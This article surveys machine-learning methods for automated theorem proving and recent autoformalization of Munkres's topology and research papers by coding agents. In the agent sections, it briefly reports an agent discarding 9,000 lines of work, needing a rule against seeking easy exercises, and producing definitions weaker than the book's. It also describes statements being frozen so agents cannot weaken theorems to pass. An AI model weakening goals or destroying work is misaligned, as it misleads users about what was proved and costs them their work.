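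The next rise on Mizar, from 75.5% to 80.7%, came from the solver cvc5 rather than from learned guidance. In *Solving Hard Mizar Problems with Instantiation and Strategy Invention*, Jakubův, Janota and Urban (2024) used cvc5 to prove 3,021 of the 14,163 problems that no ATP had yet solved. The solver replaces the variables in "for all" statements with particular terms and checks whether the resulting statements contradict each other, instead of combining general clauses.

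About half of the new proofs, 1,534, needed only existing versions of cvc5's strategies. The others came from longer runs, different translations and premises, and new strategies found by a program called Grackle. Grackle tests a set of strategies, adjusts each one on the problems where it does best, and repeats. The best strategy it found solved 14% more of the hard problems than the best existing one, with 600 seconds per problem. As with the 75% figure, a problem counts as solved if any run proved it.

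### Learned guidance in Vampire and cvc5

Martin Suda, a co-author of *ENIGMA-NG*, brought the idea to Vampire. His paper *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) used a network that evaluates a clause only by how it was derived. With this guidance, Vampire solved 41% more problems on part of SMT-LIB, a standard collection of problems for SMT solvers.

Suda (2025), in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement*, changed what the model learns from. ENIGMA puts all the picked clauses from a search into one collection of examples. Suda's method treats each pick as a separate choice among all the clauses waiting at that moment. If the network gives clause C the score l(C), its probability of selection is

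e^l(C) / (sum of e^l(D) over all waiting clauses D).

Three clauses with scores 2, 1 and 0 would have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Training raises the probabilities of clauses that later appeared in the proof. During a search, Vampire normally picks the clause with the highest score.

A graph network runs once at the start, and two smaller networks then use its results to score new clauses by both their content and their derivation. Suda trained the system on 15,000 problems from TPTP, the standard ATP collection, and tested it on about 4,500 others. With about 10 seconds per problem, it solved 20% more test problems than Vampire's default strategy.

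The networks used about a third of the computing budget, but on problems that both versions solved, the guided prover needed on average 5.5 times fewer picks. In a longer experiment, it also solved 49 problems with no earlier solution recorded in TPTP. TPTP problems come from many sources and are encoded in many ways, so this is stronger evidence than another gain on Mizar.

The model's training does not carry over well to other collections. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, trained separate models on problems from TPTP, Mizar, Isabelle and Coq. The table shows how many of 5,000 test problems Vampire solved in about 12 seconds when the training and test problems came from the same collection.

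| Library | Default strategy | With learned guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Mizar | 1,543 | 3,101 |
| Isabelle | 2,178 | 2,715 |
| Coq | 399 | 772 |

Each fully trained model did worse than Vampire's default strategy on collections other than the one it was trained on, except for the TPTP model on Mizar problems. That model lost its advantage when the team removed the Mizar problems from TPTP. The models seem to learn a good deal about how each library encodes its problems. This is consistent with ENIGMA's success on newer Mizar articles, where the encoding stayed the same. A single model trained on all four collections for 17 days did nearly as well as the separate models.

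Guidance also adds less when a prover can run many strategies in turn. After a 20-day search for good strategies, schedules that included guided strategies covered 4.1% more TPTP problems than schedules without them. The gain was 12.2% at the shorter limit of about 12 seconds, which is closer to the time a hammer allows.

Jakubův, Mikoláš Janota, Jelle Piepenbrock and Urban have used machine learning to choose which "for all" statements the SMT solver cvc5 uses. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (2026), which received funding from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cites this work. Others working on the same problem therefore know of the group's research on SMT solvers, though the citation doesn't show that they adopted its method.

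### rlCoP: proof search as a game

In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues treated proof search more like a board game. Their system, rlCoP, is based on leanCoP, a prover whose core fits into seven lines of code. The search starts with one clause, whose parts become open goals. A move connects a goal to an opposite statement, either higher up on the same branch or in another clause, which may open further goals. The proof is complete when no open goals remain.

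The original prover tries short proofs before longer ones. rlCoP instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many sequences of moves and spends more time on those that have gone well. It learns two things from its attempts. The policy estimates how promising each move is, based on how often earlier searches chose similar moves. The value estimates how likely a position is to lead to a proof, based on whether earlier attempts succeeded. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest

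w/n + 2p√(ln N / n),

where N is the number of visits to the position, n the number of times the search has tried the move, w the total value from those tries, and p the policy's estimate.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 60 times with an average value of 0.5, and the policy gives A 0.3. It has tried move B only 5 times with an average value of 0.4, but the policy gives B 0.6. A scores 0.67 and B scores 1.55, so the search tries B next. As the search tries B more often, the second term of B's score shrinks and its average value matters more.

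The original prover solved 876 of 2,003 Mizar problems with a limit of 200,000 inferences per problem, and tree search without learning solved 770 under the same limit. Over 20 rounds of proving and learning, the best result was 1,087 with only a learned policy and 856 with only a learned value. With both, rlCoP solved 1,235 in the last round.

The team then trained rlCoP on a larger Mizar collection and tested it on unseen problems, where it solved over 40% more than the original prover with the same number of inferences. Guided inferences take about four times as long, so this comparison doesn't show how many more it would solve in the same time. On the smaller set, the original prover solved only 1,034 problems even with 4 million inferences. At the average speeds that Kaliszyk and colleagues report, that many inferences would take about 62 seconds per problem, while rlCoP's 200,000 would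 take about 12. Slower inferences therefore don't cancel out rlCoP's advantage on the smaller set, although it had trained on those problems.

### Tactics, programs and conjectures

Users of proof assistants mostly work with tactics, commands that carry out one step or a routine part of a proof. Gauthier's TacticToe, for HOL4, learns from human proofs which tactics suit which goals and searches for a sequence that completes the proof. By 2018 it could prove 66.4% of the theorems in the HOL4 library within 60 seconds, according to Jakubův and colleagues. They point out that it benefits from tactics that experts wrote for this library, including some for induction, which ATPs handle badly. Its success rate is therefore not directly comparable with the 58.4% for Mizar.

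Blaauwbroek's Tactician does a similar job in Coq and learns from proofs as the user writes them. New definitions are harder to learn from, because a network trained beforehand has no vector for a concept the user has just introduced. In 2024, Blaauwbroek, Olšák and four others presented Graph2Tac, which addresses this problem within Tactician. According to *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, a graph network computes a vector for the new concept from its definition, using the vectors already stored for other concepts. Graph2Tac can then use the new concept when it recommends tactics.

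Gauthier and Urban have also used a proving-and-learning loop on integer sequences, such as 1, 4, 9, 16. A network generates short programs, the system keeps those that produce the known terms of a sequence, and the network trains on these before generating more. In 2025 Gauthier and Urban extended the method to conjecturing statements to prove by induction. Proving that two programs always produce the same sequence often requires induction, and the hard part is finding the right statement. The network generates candidate statements, the SMT solver Z3 tries to complete the proof with them, and the successful candidates become training data for the next round.

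## Translating mathematics, and the links to industry laboratories

In a 2016 paper, Urban and five Google researchers tried neural networks on premise selection. Urban's group had until then used simple learners for this task, such as nearest neighbours and naive Bayes. A later Google project reused parts of this work. Urban and his co-authors also named a second goal, translating ordinary mathematical writing into formal language, which Urban and Kaliszyk had been working on since 2014.

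### DeepMath

The older selectors described a formula by hand-designed features, such as its symbols and terms. In *DeepMath*, Alemi, Chollet and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks on the Mizar library. These networks read the formula as plain text, one character at a time.

1. One network turns the conjecture into a vector, and a second does the same for a possible premise.
2. A third network takes both vectors and estimates how likely the premise is to help prove the conjecture.
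3. The system ranks all earlier facts by this estimate. E tries the conjecture with the top 16 facts, then the top 32, and so on up to 1,024.

About 60% of the words in the translated library occur fewer than ten times, so a network has too few examples to learn their meanings. A second version therefore takes whole words as input and represents each defined symbol by the vector that the first version computed for its definition. Graph2Tac later used a similar method for new concepts in Coq.

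A network learns little from most irrelevant facts because it can easily reject them. The team therefore kept searching for irrelevant facts that the network had ranked above a useful one and added these to the training data. This doubled the number of theorems E could prove from the 16 facts the network ranked highest.

The table gives the share of about 2,700 test theorems that E proved.

| Facts allowed | Nearest neighbours | Best single network | Two networks combined |
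|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.6% | 26.8% | 30.5% |
| 128 | 58.8% | 59.0% | 61.8% |
| 1,024 | 65.1% | 66.4% | 67.9% |

The results with 128 and 1,024 facts are much higher than the 40% for the whole library because the test used only theorems that ATPs had proved in earlier experiments. The final gain over nearest neighbours was under three percentage points, although the team used up to 20 graphics processors to train each network. The networks were more useful as an addition to the old method. The best single network and nearest neighbours together proved 74.3%, and two of the networks proved 823 theorems that no ATP had proved before.

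The paper's translated problems came from Urban's MPTP, its training proofs from earlier experiments by Kaliszyk and Urban, and its improved nearest-neighbour baseline from Kaliszyk. Google provided the computing infrastructure. The paper nevertheless treats all six authors' contributions as equal.

### HolStep and HOList

Kaliszyk continued the collaboration without Urban. *HolStep* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017) provided about two million training examples from roughly 11,400 HOL Light proofs. Each example is an intermediate statement, and the task is to predict whether the finished proof used it. Half of the statements were used, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. A simple model based only on which symbols occurred reached 71% accuracy, and the best neural networks reached 83%.

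The networks did no better when they were also shown the theorem they were supposed to help prove. Kaliszyk and colleagues concluded that the networks were matching patterns in the text rather than reasoning about the proof. In the same year, Kaliszyk and three Google researchers used deep networks to choose clauses in E, the same task Jakubův and Urban had tackled with the first ENIGMA.

Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019) criticised HolStep because it was unclear how scores on a fixed dataset related to proving theorems. Their system, HOList, lets a program work directly in HOL Light. It includes a neural prover, DeepHOL, which chooses among 41 tactics and selects earlier theorems for them to use. After learning from human proofs, DeepHOL tries 2,000 randomly chosen theorems per round and trains on the proofs it finds.

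A network trained only on human proofs proved 31.7% of 3,225 theorems set aside for validation. Rounds of proving and learning raised this to 36.3%, and a version that took the chosen tactic into account when selecting theorems reached 38.9%.

Bansal and the four other authors all worked at Google, but they say they "reused several ideas" from DeepMath, including parts of the network design and the search for hard negative examples. They call Gauthier's TacticToe one of the two most similar earlier systems, though it used no deep learning. They also thank Kaliszyk, Gauthier and Urban for comments and contributions.

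They also tried an idea from a talk that Kaliszyk, Urban and others had given at the 2019 AITP conference, and trained DeepHOL on the intermediate goals of proofs as well as on whole theorems. This did not help in their implementation, which proved only 19.5% of the training theorems, compared with 55.7% for the ordinary loop. Still, the experiment shows that a company tested an idea presented at the Prague group's conference.

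### Company money and shared authors

Google also gave Urban a Faculty Research Award of $35,000 in its 2016 round. Johnson (2017), in *Google Research Awards 2016*, reports that Google funded 143 of 876 proposals in that round and that the grants offered a chance to work directly with its researchers. Amazon gave him $60,000 in 2021 for combining neural and symbolic methods in theorem proving. Amazon Science's *Josef Urban* lists a second award, in 2023, for work on program synthesis and learned reasoning. These sums are small beside the EUR 1.5 million from the European Research Council. The awards are evidence that the companies were interested in the research, but not that they used the results.

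The connection to Google DeepMind is weaker than the one to the HOList team. Henryk Michalewski worked on rlCoP with Kaliszyk, Urban and Olšák, and co-supervised Piotrowski. He and 19 co-authors wrote *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026), which introduces AlphaProof Nexus, a system that combines language models with the Lean proof assistant.

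A shared author shows that two groups had contact, but doesn't show that one adopted the other's method. The paper presents two other DeepMind systems as its models: AlphaEvolve, which improves programs by repeated variation and selection, and AlphaProof, which learns to prove olympiad-level problems in Lean. AlphaProof Nexus uses a formula similar to rlCoP's to choose which earlier attempts to develop, but such formulas come from research on game-playing programs, which both teams could have drawn on independently.

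### From LaTeX to Mizar

Autoformalization is the machine translation of mathematics from text written for people into the language of a proof assistant. The idea is much older than Urban's work. Bryant and colleagues trace it to doctoral theses by Daniel Bobrow in 1964 and Paul Abrahams in 1966.

In 2014 Kaliszyk, Urban, Vyskočil and Geuvers proposed that programs learn to translate informal mathematical texts into formal ones from paired examples. Mathematical notation is often ambiguous. For example, f⁻¹ can mean the inverse of a function or one divided by its value. Their first systems therefore used a grammar that assigns a probability to each possible reading of a sentence. The systems can reject readings whose types do not fit together and use a hammer to check whether the remaining ones are provable.

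In 2018 Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban turned to neural networks of the kind used to translate between human languages. These networks used attention, a mechanism that lets a model focus on different parts of the input as it writes each part of the output. To make training data, the team used a program that converted formal statements from Mizar into LaTeX, the usual format for mathematical papers. This produced a large set of matching pairs without anyone having to write them, and the network learned to translate the LaTeX back into Mizar's formal language.

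Urban recalls that the results were "surprisingly good" and suggested that a 2014 forecast of 25 years until usable autoformalization was too cautious. However, program-generated LaTeX is more regular than human writing and leaves out fewer steps, so success on it was only weak evidence that the method would work on a textbook. Wang, Kaliszyk and Urban published a further study with Chad Brown in 2020.

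#### Who introduced autoformalization?

Bryant and colleagues write that several deep-learning groups have followed this line of research since 2020. One of their examples is *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, a 2022 paper by Yuhuai Wu, Albert Jiang, Szegedy and others. Kaliszyk and Urban helped write this history, so it is partly their own assessment of their influence.

DeepMath independently supports some of this. In 2016 it already used the word "autoformalization" and called the lack of it one of two main bottlenecks in formal mathematics. It argued that automated reasoning could filter out bad translations, while good translations would provide more proofs to learn from. Szegedy co-wrote both DeepMath and the 2022 paper, so at least one member of the 2022 team had written about the idea with Urban six years earlier. This does not show that the team adopted Wang's translation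 method.

Urban claims to have "likely coined" the term "autoformalization" in a 2014 conference talk. In a footnote about industry teams' enthusiasm for the subject, Urban objects to a later claim of "introducing autoformalization". The 2016 paper supports this objection with regard to the word, and the early theses show that the general idea is older than the 2010s. Large language models changed how much ordinary mathematics a machine could translate. Urban had mostly moved to other topics after 2020, when companies with far greater resources entered the field.

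### A topology textbook in Megalodon

Urban came back to autoformalization in late 2025 because Goertzel, a former doctoral student, reported good progress with coding agents. These are large language models that edit files and run programs on their own over many steps.

Urban's usual test was a four-page paper on the Ramsey number R(3,6), the smallest number of people that guarantees either three who all know each other or six who are all strangers. Chatbots had not managed to formalize it. Goertzel produced a complete Lean proof of about 13,000 lines with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His progress reports prompted Urban's own experiment, which began before Goertzel finished the proof.

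On 21 November 2025 Urban set an agent to work on the 39 sections (241 pages) of general topology in James Munkres's textbook. The agent wrote for Megalodon, Chad Brown's little-known proof assistant, which has a small library of set theory and real numbers. For most of the work Urban used OpenAI's Codex with the model ChatGPT 5.2.

The agent wrote definitions and proofs, ran the checker, read the errors and tried again. Whenever the screen had not changed for a minute, a script prompted the agent to reread a file of rules and continue. Urban estimates that the script did this 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks.

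Many of the rules were responses to problems. For example, after the agent discarded 9,000 lines of work, Urban told it to compare the size of each new backup with the last one. Other rules required it to stop looking for easy exercises and to check which theorems still depended on unproved ones.

Between 22 December and 4 January the agent wrote about 130,000 lines, which brought the total to 160,000. The figure of $100 is the cost of half a month of a $200 monthly subscription. The work would have cost far more at metered prices. A tracking tool recorded almost $900 in three days.

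The hardest theorem to prove was the Tietze extension theorem, which allows a continuous real-valued function on a closed part of a suitable space to be extended to the whole space. Munkres's proof adds up an infinite series of functions, but the book covers some of the necessary background eight sections later. The agent first wrote out the terms of the series one by one, up to the twelfth, producing about 6,000 lines that the final proof did not need. It then moved the missing background ahead of the theorem and completed the proof, which is 10,369 lines long and took about 20 hours.

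A hammer could in principle have filled in many of these steps. Megalodon's hammer can send problems to Vampire, but it does not select premises or turn Vampire's answer into a Megalodon proof. Urban found that it had "not been very useful", so the agent had to write the detailed proofs itself.

### The same textbook in Isabelle

In March 2026 Bryant, Huerta y Munive, Kaliszyk and Urban started again on the same book in Isabelle, where they could use Sledgehammer. ChatGPT 5.2 wrote most of the definitions and statements and many of the proofs, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then completed the rest. After 24 active days the agents had written 85,472 lines with 806 proved results and no gaps. Of these results, 195 correspond to numbered statements in the book and the rest are supporting lemmas.

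The team developed a method that uses "sorry", Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof.

1. The agent writes the outline of a proof and puts "sorry" at every step.
2. Isabelle checks that the outline is well formed.
3. Sledgehammer tries all the steps in one batch, with ten seconds for each.
4. The agent replaces each placeholder with the fastest proof found.
5. If Sledgehammer fails on a step, the agent divides it into smaller ones and repeats the process.

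The language model plans the proof, and the hammer finds the premises and fills in the details. MaSh makes up half of Sledgehammer's default selector, so the agents presumably also relied on Kühlwein's doctoral work.

| | Megalodon | Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Active time | About 14 days | 24 days |
| Lines written in that time | About 130,000 | 85,472 |
| Remaining gaps | Significant | None |
| Urysohn lemma, main proof | 2,964 lines | 287 lines |
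| Tietze extension theorem, main proof | 10,369 lines | 324 lines |

The proofs differ in length partly because they are organised differently. In Isabelle the agents moved much of the work into separate lemmas, and the whole section on Tietze's theorem takes up 3,597 lines. Bryant and colleagues credit Sledgehammer with much of the reduction in gaps. But Isabelle also has a far larger library, the second model was newer, and the Megalodon project included exercises, which the Isabelle project left out. The comparison therefore cannot isolate Sledgehammer's effect.

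People supervised the agents but wrote none of the Isabelle code. In the second phase, a script sent 635 of the 764 messages to the agent and a person sent the other 129. Of these, 59 were corrections, most often because the agent had used slow automatic tactics without limits. This phase effectively cost about $160, compared with an estimated $8,895 at metered prices.

Isabelle checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement has the same meaning as the one in the textbook. The team found several mismatches when they reviewed the work by hand.

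- The definition of a topology on a set X does not require the open sets to lie inside X. It therefore accepts {∅, {0}, {1}, {0, 1}} as a topology on {0}.
- The theorem that a product of finitely many compact spaces is compact covers only two spaces.
- The lemma numbered 23.1 merely restates the definition of connectedness, while Munkres's lemma is a different result about subspaces.

The reviewers concluded that none of the proved theorems was false, but that other people would need to repair the definitions before building on them. They estimated that the repairs would take an expert days rather than weeks. "All 806 results proved" therefore refers to the formal statements, some of which are weaker than those in the book.

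Paulson and Dominic Mulligan tested a different approach on one of these theorems, Urysohn's metrization theorem. Using Amazon's Isabelle/Assistant and the same Claude model, Paulson obtained a 275-line proof in about two and a half hours, compared with 1,196 lines for the main proof in the larger project. Paulson's proof was shorter because it used Isabelle's existing topology library, whereas the agents in the larger project wrote their own definitions.

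### Results from other groups

Researchers outside Urban's circle have moved from translating known proofs to finding new ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues used Google's Gemini model to translate 492 open conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) into Lean. To catch bad translations, they required AlphaProof Nexus to show that each formal definition gave the correct first terms of its sequence. The system then proved 44 of the conjectures, and people checked that these were correctly translated and previously unproved. It also solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and collaborators.

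In the full version, many copies of a language model edit partial Lean proofs. Other models rank these attempts, and AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. A basic version uses only the language model and Lean's error messages. When the team later tried it on the nine Erdős problems, it also solved them all, but it cost more than the full version on the harder ones.

A simpler agent later did better on the integer sequences. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave general language models a command line, a text editor, Lean and mathematical software, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 proved or disproved 147 of the same 492 conjectures. With a limit of $200, the newer Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100.

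Claude Opus 4.8 was about three months newer than the Gemini model in AlphaProof Nexus, which may explain part of the difference. Adamczewski also did not recheck the translations, so some of the 147 may be easier than the original conjectures. Most of the conjectures had probably received little attention from mathematicians. Even so, the agent settled many open questions without a separately trained premise selector or a learned guide for the search, the kinds of tool that Urban's group had spent years developing.

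Other projects formalize recent research papers. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) produced complete Lean proofs of seven theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, about 27,000 lines in all.

In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026) reports much larger projects and says that research-level formalization went from possible to easy in six months. One project, with collaborators, formalized a well-known theorem by Caffarelli, Kohn and Nirenberg about the equations of fluid flow in roughly 48 hours and 414,000 lines of Lean. Another formalized a 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vlad Vicol in about 36 hours.

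These results come from one experienced user, and a large number of lines can also mean that the proofs are inefficient. Armstrong uses several agents at once, with cheaper models writing most of the code and stronger ones correcting it. The agents write the most important statements first and freeze them, so no agent can later weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. Someone still has to check that the frozen statements are the right ones.
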